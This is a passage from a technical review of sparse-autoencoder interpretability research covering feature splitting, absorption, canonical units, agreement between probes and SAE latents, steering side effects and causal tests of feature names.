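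Another design in the study, H-SAE, builds in a hierarchy by giving each of 361 general parent latents 16 child latents meant to be narrower. Parents and children fired together as intended, but the children were rarely more specific than their parents. An architecture can therefore guarantee which latents fire together without making their meanings hierarchical.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argued against the idea that a large enough SAE might find a single correct list of the model's features, which would make splitting a problem only for small SAEs. They define canonical units as a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

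"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with a method called SAE stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and the paper calls it novel. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and adding the latent counts it twice. Latents of this second kind, called reconstruction latents, replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE instead of being added alongside them. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 the paper classes a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7.

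Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with an SAE of 768 latents. One of these fired on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smaller SAE had cosine similarities of only about 0.3 with it. Leask and colleagues moved step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping the others, and reconstruction improved on average at each step. This shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete, though few researchers would have expected 768 latents to cover everything in GPT-2.

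Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if they combined them, which is evidence against latents being atomic. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can describe any coloured shape with six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active at a time. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The larger SAE is sparser but has no latent for "blue" alone.

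To look for such combinations, they trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to describe each of the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 SAE. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

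The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these descriptions miss much of what distinguishes one latent from another. The model may also use a direction as a single unit even if it can be broken down. "Einstein" could share a component with "Germany" because the two are related, even if the model also represents Einstein as a single item. Leask and colleagues concluded that enlarging an SAE is unlikely to find canonical units, though they did not rule out that such units exist. They advised researchers to try several sizes and pick the one that suits the task.

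### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start from the opposite assumption, that a correct list exists, and work out what SAEs should find if it does. They postulate that every activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed list,

h = Az,

where the M columns of A are the atomic directions and z lists their strengths. The strengths are never negative, and at most K of them are above zero. The directions must also differ enough that two different sparse combinations never give the same activation.

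Their first theorem also assumes richness, meaning that every combination of K atoms occurs somewhere, with sufficiently varied strengths. The atomic dictionary is then unique for its size and K, as in the theorem that Song and colleagues adapted. The new theorem also shows that no dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active features, and that a smaller dictionary would need at least 2K for some activations. Richness is a strong assumption because many combinations of concepts never occur together in sensible text.

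Real SAEs are much smaller than M and reconstruct activations only approximately. The theorem that applies to them, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, says that an SAE with m latents recovers every atom common enough to satisfy

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m),

where pᵢ is the share of inputs that contain atom i, T(m) is the total of these shares for all atoms beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more atoms pass. A latent that matches an atom in a small SAE should therefore also appear in every larger one. The theorem requires that any atom sometimes appears without any other given atom, that training comes close to the lowest possible error, and that the SAE has the right number of active latents, K.

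The guarantee is weak. Suppose the shares fall off as 1/i², so the tenth most common atom is a hundredth as common as the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the condition becomes i ≤ √(m/C). Even with C = 1, the guarantee covers only the 64 most common atoms for an SAE with 4,096 latents. The theory predicts that some latents persist, but experiments are needed to measure what fraction do.

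Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron ones had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. When they matched latents by how strongly their activations correlated on the same texts, the shares were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

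The figure of about 70% comes from a favourable dictionary size. At 32,768 latents, the shares were 49% and 39%, even though matches were required in only two larger SAEs. But much of that loss is unrelated to size, since two Gemini SAEs with 32,768 latents that differed only in their random seed shared just 54% of their directions.

They also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets without it. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched across pairs of collections. Some pairs shared texts, which may explain the higher figures. With principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%.

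The most striking prediction is about splitting. If the atoms include both "starts with a" and "starts with ab", a large enough SAE should have room for both, so a general latent that disappears at one size should return at a larger one. Peng and colleagues tested this with 200,000 English words. For each size, they found the Gemini latent that best detected words starting with "a" and checked how often it fired on words with four longer prefixes:

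| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most words beginning with "a". At 131,072, the general latent had reappeared and the narrow ones remained. Other letters followed the same pattern. For three sets of categories (word prefixes, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species), average F1 at every level of the hierarchy was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. Peng and colleagues chose each latent on one half of the data and scored it on the other, which removes most of the advantage that larger dictionaries get from chance matches.

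They explain the pattern with "molecules", latents that mix several atoms. Suppose an SAE has only one latent for pets. Its direction will be mostly "pet" with a little "dog" and "cat", much as in feature hedging, and it will fire on every pet. With two latents, the best solution is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent fires on all pets. With three, the SAE can have one for each atom. The latents for two-letter prefixes beginning with "a" fit this account. The median cosine similarity between their directions was 0.14 at 32,768 latents and 0.01 at 131,072, as if they had lost a shared "a" component.

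### Why sparsity may decide the matter

Both groups found SAE latents that combine simpler concepts, but Leask and colleagues expect larger dictionaries to contain more of them, while Peng and colleagues expect fewer. The experiments also differ in how many latents could be active. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries grew 128-fold, while the average number of active latents rose only from 35 to 44. Peng and colleagues raised the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as their dictionaries grew. When they also gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents, the dip in the general "a" latent disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too tight a limit on active latents.

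The same reasoning helps explain why absorption follows from one theory and not the other. Silencing the "starts with S" latent always lowers an L1 penalty, because the penalty grows with activity. The recovery principle instead assumes a limit of K active latents and no penalty below it, so an SAE with enough active latents gains nothing from absorption. The theorem's version for hierarchies also assumes that a narrow feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. If "short" had strength 2 and "starts with S" had strength 1, a fully absorbing latent would add two units of the S direction when the activation contains only one, and no latent can subtract the excess.

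Nobody knows K for a real language model. In Gemma Scope, raising the number of active latents increased the recall of the letter latents but lowered their precision. Peng and colleagues' simulations suggest that the number does not have to be exactly right, but a researcher choosing an SAE still cannot tell whether it meets the theorem's conditions.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to models that write text. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, and search engines compare these vectors to find texts on similar subjects. A generative model's activations must also carry what it needs to predict the next token, such as grammar and position. Training an embedding model may favour tidy directions for topics, but the continent of a city was still not reliably detectable at any dictionary size until the researchers put the city's name into a question about its continent.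 In an embedding model, a label such as "deception" can also only describe the text. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

Common features were also more likely to persist. At the three largest dictionary sizes tested for this, how often a latent fired predicted whether it would persist, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. The concepts that matter most to safety auditors, such as sabotage, are likely to be rare in ordinary text, so the 70% figure may be too optimistic for them.

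### What a name refers to after a split

Sometimes a split feature only needs more precise names. Narrower labels would accurately describe the two latents for lowercase and capital L, and a researcher who wants to detect the letter in general can use both. Splitting can also correct a misleading name. In Peng and colleagues' SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films. These texts share a word but no single concept, so the name "transform" is misleading. With 131,072 latents, the films and the electrical devices had separate latents.

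After absorption, the general latent keeps its old name but covers only part of the concept. *Tree SAE* describes a latent for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", which has its own latent. The accurate label would be "female names except Lily", but an explainer that sees only the strongest examples has no evidence of the exception. Grouping latents works for the letter L but is less practical here, because the group might need a separate latent for every absorbed name.

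Other divisions, like the latents for words beginning with "sta" that DECODE's users found, follow no distinction people would draw. Hierarchies can be arbitrary too. Grandien and colleagues found a latent for birds, with chickens below it and roosters, hens and eggs below those, but the bird group also included angels, probably because of their wings. Another latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The model they used, CLIP, learned from images paired with captions, and "pool" can mean either the water or the game. If a larger dictionary split this latent in two, the halves would not be narrower versions of one concept.

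## Whether different methods agree on a concept and keep concepts apart

Researchers might find one "deception" feature by training a probe and another by labelling an SAE latent. If the two features' scores agree on the same texts, this supports the name, as long as neither feature's scores agree just as well with measures of other concepts. Researchers can check both conditions with Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix.

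### A matrix for features

In a matrix for a language model, the traits are concepts. The methods could be linear probes, SAE latents, difference-in-means directions and model judges, which are language models that read a text and rate how much of a concept it contains. Researchers use every method to score the same texts for every concept, then correlate each set of scores with every other set. Five concepts and four methods give 20 measures and 190 correlations.

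An invented example with two concepts and two methods shows how the test works. Each figure in brackets is a reliability, the correlation between a measure and a retrained version of it.

| | Deception probe | Fiction probe | Deception latent | Fiction latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | (0.90) | | | |
| Fiction probe | 0.60 | (0.90) | | |
| Deception latent | 0.45 | 0.30 | (0.85) | |
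| Fiction latent | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 | (0.85) |

The deception probe and the deception latent correlate at 0.45. This is well above zero and higher than the correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 between a deception measure and a fiction measure of the other type, so the methods partly agree. But Campbell and Fiske also required two methods measuring the same trait to correlate more strongly than two traits measured by the same method. These measures don't meet that requirement, because the deception and fiction probes correlate at 0.60. The deception probe shares 36% of its variance with the fiction probe and only 20% with the deception latent.

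The probes may correlate because something irrelevant, such as the length of the text, affects both, or because the deceptive texts in this collection really are more often fictional. The second explanation would also make the two latents correlate. Their correlation is only 0.30, which suggests that the probes share an irrelevant influence. This evidence is weak, however, because latents that miss many cases would also correlate less.

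A better test is to vary one concept while keeping the other constant. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) allows measures of correlated concepts to correlate, but requires that a score not depend on the other concept once the target concept is held fixed. For example, a researcher could rewrite a deceptive news report as a short story containing the same lie and check that the deception score stays the same. This check applies Meredith's definition of invariance, with fiction as the condition G.

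The correlation between a latent and a probe can also be low because the latent fires rarely. If a latent fires on 5% of texts and a probe flags 20%, their yes-or-no outputs cannot correlate above 0.46, even if the probe flags every text on which the latent fires. Two probes that each flag 20% of texts have no such limit. Researchers can make the comparison fair by setting thresholds so that each measure flags the same share of texts.

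Shared methods distort AI measurements. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Benchmarks for different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks for the same capability did. Sometimes benchmarks with the same design, such as the same scoring format, agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept. One benchmark of social bias agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues could only use existing benchmarks, which didn't cover every combination of concept and method. Interpretability researchers can cover every combination, because they can train each kind of feature for any concept they have labelled.

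### Sentences with four known concepts

Texts rarely come with a complete list of the concepts in them, so Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar. Each sentence had a known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. In the training sentences, they could set the correlation between two values, such as science and positive sentiment, anywhere from 0 to 1. The concepts in the test sentences were uncorrelated.

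They ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B and trained several types of SAE on the activations, including ReLU and TopK. A less common type, the sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE), is trained on the difference between the activations of two sentences. For comparison, they trained logistic probes on the concept labels and used public SAEs that others had trained on ordinary text.

Their first measure, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), tests how well single latents match the known concepts:

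MCC = (1/n) Σ_j r_j

For each value of a concept, such as "past", they found the latent whose strength correlated best with it on the training sentences, then calculated that latent's correlation with the value on the test sentences. Here r_j is the average of these test correlations over the values of concept j, and n is the number of concepts. An MCC of 1 would mean that every value had a latent perfectly correlated with it.

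Disentanglement measures whether a latent is useful for predicting only one concept. If P_ij is the share of latent i's usefulness that goes to concept j, then with four concepts

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log₄ P_ij.

A latent that helps predict only tense has a D of 1. If it helps equally with tense and voice, D is 0.5, and if it helps equally with all four concepts, D is 0.

Completeness reverses the question and measures whether one latent is enough to predict a concept. If R_ij is the share of the prediction of concept j that comes from latent i, and F is the number of latents, then

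C_j = 1 + Σ_i R_ij log_F R_ij.

A concept that depends on a single latent has a C of 1. If it depends equally on ten latents out of 10,000, C is 0.75.

The SAEs had high disentanglement, meaning that most latents responded to one concept, but low completeness, meaning that the information about each concept was spread across many latents. For most SAE types, sparse probes improved little beyond about ten latents, but with ReLU SAEs they were still improving at 50. This is partly because no single latent could capture all four domains, but the probes also needed several latents for a single value such as "science". The models' original neurons did worse than the SAEs on disentanglement, which supports the claim that SAEs separate concepts better than neurons do.

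The supervised probes had clearly higher MCCs than the SAEs until the correlation between the two chosen values reached about 0.9, when the probes' scores fell sharply. The SSAEs' scores stayed steady even when the two values always occurred together. A probe cannot be expected to tell two concepts apart if its training examples never separate them. However, Mueller and colleagues cite a theoretical result that SSAEs can recover concepts from how those concepts shift between sentences.

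### What steering does to the other concepts

High disentanglement suggests that steering a latent should change only its own concept. Mueller and colleagues tested this by setting the best latent for each value to five times its highest observed strength. Probes on the model's last layer then measured how the log odds of every value changed. Selectivity compares the intended change with the side effects:

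selectivity = |change in the target value| / Σ |changes in the values of other concepts|.

If steering a "past" latent changes the log odds of "past" by 3 and those of the values of other concepts by a total of 6, its selectivity is 0.5. Independence has the same numerator, but its denominator adds up the changes in the target value when researchers steer the latents for other concepts. These were the averages when the correlation between science and positive sentiment was 0.1:

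| SAE type | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| SSAE | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The best individual scores were much higher, up to 1.67 for independence and 1.01 for selectivity. Raising the correlation in the training data to 0.9 had no consistent effect. The TopK averages fell on Pythia but rose on Gemma, to 0.76 for independence and 0.67 for selectivity.

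The average selectivities look worse than they are because each denominator sums the changes in many values. For a "past" latent, the sum covers nine values of other concepts. At a selectivity of 0.29, each of the nine changes on average by about 38% as much as the target, and at 0.84 by about 13%. The side effects were therefore large for ReLU SAEs but fairly modest for the TopK SAE on Pythia.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once, and the combined effect almost exactly equalled the sum of the separate effects (R² between 0.98 and 1.00). So the side effects do not come from latents interfering with one another. If a "science" latent raises the log odds of science by 3 and those of positive sentiment by 1, it does so whether or not the sentiment latent is also steered. Two latents can act separately in this sense even though both change the same concept. Choosing latents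 by their estimated effect on the last-layer probes, rather than by correlation, produced larger changes but slightly lower selectivity.

These results depend on the probes used to detect the side effects. On ordinary sentences, the probes performed at chance on concepts other than their own, as they should. But setting a latent to five times its highest strength may produce activations unlike any in the probes' training data, so an apparent change in sentiment could partly be an error by the sentiment probe. The experiment also covers only four concepts in simple sentences. Even so, changing a latent that tracks one concept in ordinary text can clearly affect other concepts too.

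### Latents against supervised methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using Gemma 2 models. It took its concepts from the automatic labels of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, a public website, and tested how well each method distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it. Difference-in-means directions had an average AUROC of 0.942 and linear probes 0.940, but the latents that carried the labels averaged only 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the best latent for each concept raised that average to 0.917.

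The low score applies to anyone who picks a latent by name, because it tests the latent together with its label. The higher score shows that the dictionary usually contained a latent that tracked the concept fairly well, though often under another name. Much of the gap between SAEs and supervised methods in this test therefore came from labelling.

In a second test, Wu and colleagues steered the models and had a language model rate the output. Simple baselines again did better than SAEs, and prompting the model to include the concept did better still.

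Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether SAEs help researchers build detectors. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each task, they picked the latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and trained a logistic probe on those. They then compared choosing the best of five standard methods on validation data with choosing from those five plus SAE probes. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score, even though an SAE probe did best on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks. SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when training examples were few, when one class was rare, or when some training labels were wrong.

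This is good evidence against using SAEs to build detectors, but weaker evidence about whether the latents are named correctly, because a probe that combines 128 latents does not test any single label. In one part of the study, though, a label was a useful guide. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the eight latents with the largest differences included one labelled "mentions of living rooms" and another labelled as responding to materials for scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the latents by the relevance of their labels. Keeping only the living-room latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on test sentences in a different language.

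SAEs did better on a task where researchers already understood how the model works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that GPT-2 solves the task by tracking the two names and their order. Makelov and colleagues built a supervised dictionary with one direction for each value of these attributes. They computed each direction by subtracting the mean activation over all sentences from the mean over sentences with that value. To change "Mary" to "Mike", they subtracted the "Mary" direction and added the "Mike" direction. They counted the edit as accurate if GPT-2 then predicted the same next word as it did with the activation from a sentence that really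 contained "Mike". For the SAEs, an edit could remove one latent and add another.

Among SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, basic ReLU SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but TopK SAEs were competitive, as were gated ones (which decide separately whether a latent is on and how strong it is) to a lesser extent. Basic SAEs trained on general web text did worse still. The SAEs did best when the researchers chose latents for their effect on the activation, without regard to interpretation. The supervised dictionary had a larger advantage when they had to choose the latents that best matched "Mary" and "Mike". So an SAE can separate the right information without putting it in the latents that best fit the names.

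### Results since AxBench

Later work supports the view that poor labels limit how well SAEs work. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired, then found the tag that this share predicted best. They removed rare tags and any latents with little estimated effect on the output, then kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

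On AxBench's steering test, these latents scored close to LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a small set of added weights, though prompting still scored higher. A random sample of latents with their Neuronpedia labels scored about as badly as AxBench had reported. Removing the filter that selected latents for their effect on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen because they responded to a topic could usually also make the model write about it. But Jørgensen and Hansen selected the best matches for popular topics and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent. Their result shows that the new names are accurate for some latents, but not how many latents in a dictionary have accurate names.

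*SAE-Audit* (2026) compares SAE latents with unsupervised alternatives on descriptions of clinical trials. Measured against experts' annotations, SAE latents detected 58 attributes with an F1 above 0.5, compared with 19 for a dictionary of random directions and 5 for the model's neurons. This advantage over random directions is larger than the one Korznikov and colleagues found for fully trained SAEs in their own tests. It is also stronger evidence for the latents' names than a labelling score, because it comes from comparison with human labels.

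The scores that researchers use to judge SAEs can also disagree. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared established measures of how interpretable an image model's latents are and found that they did not correlate with one another. If these measures are all meant to measure interpretability, they fail the convergent half of Campbell and Fiske's test. A ranking of SAEs by one measure may therefore not hold under another.

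### Accurate probes that track something else

The supervised methods in these comparisons are also imperfect standards. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on ResNet50, an image model, then tried to match them with probes trained without images of the object.

For the concept "horse", researchers first trained an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. The second probe's training data contained no horses, so it could learn only what the false positives had in common, such as fields or fences.

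The second kind of probe had an average accuracy of 74% on real examples of the objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The directions of the two probes in each pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The probes for "sink" and "toilet", two objects found in the same rooms, had a cosine similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues concluded that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the object.

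The accuracy figures are convincing evidence that a probe can be accurate without tracking its concept. The cosine is harder to interpret because the second probe's positive examples were images on which the first probe had scored high, so the two directions would tend to be similar whatever the images showed. Some false positives may also have contained cows or dogs, which have legs and fur as horses do, and a probe that uses these features is not relying on the background. The result still weakens any argument that a latent must be mislabelled because it disagrees with an accurate probe.

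### What disagreement can mean

If a deception latent and a deception probe disagree, one of them may be wrong. Researchers can find out which by taking the lies out of the texts and seeing which score falls. This causal test follows from Borsboom and colleagues' definition.

The concept may also have several parts. Desai and colleagues point out that two reasoning benchmarks may disagree because they define reasoning in different but valid ways. Suppose a probe learned deception from false statements, while a model judge also counts misleading omissions. They might agree on 95 of 100 texts with false statements but only 40 of 100 with misleading omissions. The overall agreement of 68% would not show that they almost always agree on false statements. Replacing "deception" with two narrower names would remove most of the conflict. Some concepts may need several directions even under a single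 definition. *MAxBench* (2026) extends the comparison of probes, difference-in-means and SAEs to concepts with more than two values.

A probe and a difference-in-means direction may also disagree because they capture different things. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a probe's direction as a filter, from which the concept is easiest to read, and a difference in means as a pattern, along which the activations move when the concept changes. Suppose a concept raises the first number of an activation by 1 and the second by 3, but the second also varies widely with the length of the text. The difference in means is (1, 3). The best probe gives the noisy second number no weight, so its direction is (1, 0). The cosine between the two directions is only 0.32, although both are correct. The probe measures the concept better here, because a score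 based on (1, 3) would also depend on length.

This may help explain a result in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026). Logistic probes separated held-out examples perfectly in 67% of the cases tested, compared with 17% for difference-in-means directions. The difference-in-means failures were concentrated on deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. Logistic probes did as well as usual or better on the last three, so the activations contained information about those concepts that the difference in means did not capture.

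A low cosine can also reflect unreliable estimates. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports an English-language case in which difference-in-means directions from two halves of the data agreed at 0.86, but probe weights at only 0.52. The researchers had chosen the model's layer to make the difference-in-means directions stable, so the comparison favoured that method. Still, if two probes for one concept agree at 0.52, a cosine of 0.5 between a probe and a latent is little evidence that they track different concepts.

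Different directions can also have similar effects on the model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares directions meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Two difference-in-means directions, built from different sets of examples, had a cosine of 0.80 on Gemma 3 12B, 0.26 on Gemma 3 4B and −0.01 on Qwen 3.5 9B. Directions found by optimisation were almost perpendicular to both, yet had comparable effects on behaviour. The entries in a multitrait-multimethod matrix should therefore be correlations between scores on the same texts, with cosines reported separately.

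### Agreement from shared labels

Methods can also agree because the same labeling errors shaped them. Suppose a model judge labels 1,000 texts and wrongly marks all 100 satirical ones as deceptive. A researcher uses these labels to train a probe and to choose the best latent from a dictionary. The probe and the latent are then both likely to respond to satire. They will appear to agree with each other and with the judge on deception if the same judge also labels the test texts.

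Shared examples can have the same effect even when every label is correct. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, from layer 8 onwards, probes for laughter, emotion and accent worked almost as well on SAE latents as on the original activations. But the Welsh and New Zealand accents had only one speaker each. For these accents, two probes that recognised the speaker's voice would agree as closely as two that recognised the accent.

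One advantage of an SAE is that its training uses no concept labels. If an explainer names a latent from its examples, and the latent matches annotations by people who did not help name it, the agreement cannot come from shared labels. Using those annotations to choose the latent loses part of this advantage, because some of the thousands of latents will fit the annotators' mistakes as well as the concept. Researchers can keep the evidence separate by choosing the latent with one group's annotations and testing it with another's. Both groups could still share a mistaken idea of a concept like deception, so the test should also include texts for which the likely mistakes and the concept give different labels, such as honest satire and deceptive news.

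## Whether interventions support a feature's name

If a probe and an SAE latent agree on which texts contain deception, information about deception is probably present in the model's activations, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the feature and record what happens to the output. A clear effect does not confirm the feature's name, although researchers often treat it as confirmation, because a feature with the wrong name can also have a large effect. Nor does the lack of an effect show that the name is wrong.

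### Readable and used

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still identified the tense of new sentences from one of these networks with 83% accuracy, the same as for a network trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Much of the tense information came from the word vectors the networks started with. When a network trained on ordinary pairs started from random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

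Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from BERT's activations. Their method trains a linear probe for the property, projects out the directions it uses, and repeats until a new probe does barely better than always guessing the commonest answer. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. They then measured how often BERT predicted the right word:

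| Property | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy before | After random deletion | After deleting the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92% | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entities | 94% | 94.0% | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 94.2% |

BERT needed information about part of speech for this task but not about where phrases start, though a probe could detect both. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much the task depended on the property. The figures in the table are for words left visible in BERT's input. When BERT predicted hidden words, as in its training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So a property that looks unused in one task may matter slightly in another.

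Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, set out which evidence supports which claim, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

- If certain activations correlate with refusal, researchers can say that refusal is readable from that layer.
- If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they can say that this intervention affects refusal on prompts like those tested.
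- To say that the model would have refused one particular prompt if its activations had been different, they also need assumptions about what else stays the same.

Researchers can use a direction that makes a model more polite to control politeness, but this does not establish that the model normally represents politeness along that direction. The direction may mix several concepts or work through a mechanism the model does not ordinarily use. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that 53.5% used language that could suggest more than the method supported. Language models classified most of the claims, and words such as "encodes" counted as the strongest kind of claim even though many researchers use them loosely. The figure fell to 47% when such conventional wording was not counted as overstatement.

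### What ablation and steering can show

Ablating a feature tests whether the model's output depends on it for the inputs in the experiment. If the output does not change, the model may not use the concept, or other latents may carry the same information. Steering tests whether a direction can change the output, but even if it can, the model may not use that direction on ordinary text.

An intervention can have a strong, repeatable effect without showing which name for a feature is correct. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a translation model whose training data mentions male doctors but no female doctors and no other men. One neuron makes the model choose the Spanish masculine article "el". "Doctor" and "male" describe the neuron's activity equally well, and switching it off has the same result whichever name is correct. Researchers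 could distinguish between the names only by testing new inputs, such as a sentence about a female doctor.

Almost any change to an activation alters the output a little, so an intervention's effect needs to be compared with that of a control. Random directions are the usual control, but they may be too weak. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) found that SAE directions damaged performance on unrelated tasks in three language models, while random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did not. A feature can therefore have a larger effect than a random direction for reasons unrelated to its name. Other latents that fire about as often as the feature make a stricter control.

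Researchers also need to measure how an intervention affects everything the feature's name does not cover. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on toy models, compares an ablation's effect on its target with its effect on everything else. A ratio near 1 means the ablation did only general damage. Mueller and colleagues' selectivity score applies the same idea to steering. The audit also shows that a test can fail for a trivial reason. Its first steering code recorded an effect of exactly zero for one feature because the latent's direction was opposite to the true one, so the code pushed the feature the wrong way. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also checks whether steering pushes the output the same way in different contexts. It found that easily computed statistics of a feature can predict its side effects,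 but that the useful statistics differ between models.

A dose-response test repeats the intervention at several strengths. If the feature's name is right, stronger interventions should generally produce more of the same effect. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* describes latents labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. When these latents were steered, Qwen3 1.7B switched to a contemplative voice and Gemma 2 2B switched to a collective "we". The label described the texts that activated the latents but not the effect of steering them.

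Interventions should also use activation strengths that the model normally produces. Clamping a latent to ten times its highest observed strength, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, creates activations that did not occur in the later layers' training. A strange result may then be due more to those layers than to the feature. Using the latent's strength on another real input reduces this problem, though the combination of latents may still be unusual.

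### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured separately what a latent responds to and what it promotes. For each latent, they applied the model's output weights to its direction, a technique called the logit lens, and listed the 20 tokens that came out on top. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they steered the latent hard on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and calculated

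S_out = P(with steering) − P(without steering), where P = (1 − r/|V|)·p.

Here p and r are the probability and rank of the best-placed token from the list, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the previous word had been "primary". A test that counted appearances of "primary" in the output would have rejected the name, even though it correctly describes what the latent detects. In layer 22, a latent for "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0, and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair. This latent may fire on descriptions in which "hair" is a likely next word, but the steering result does not show which inputs activate it.

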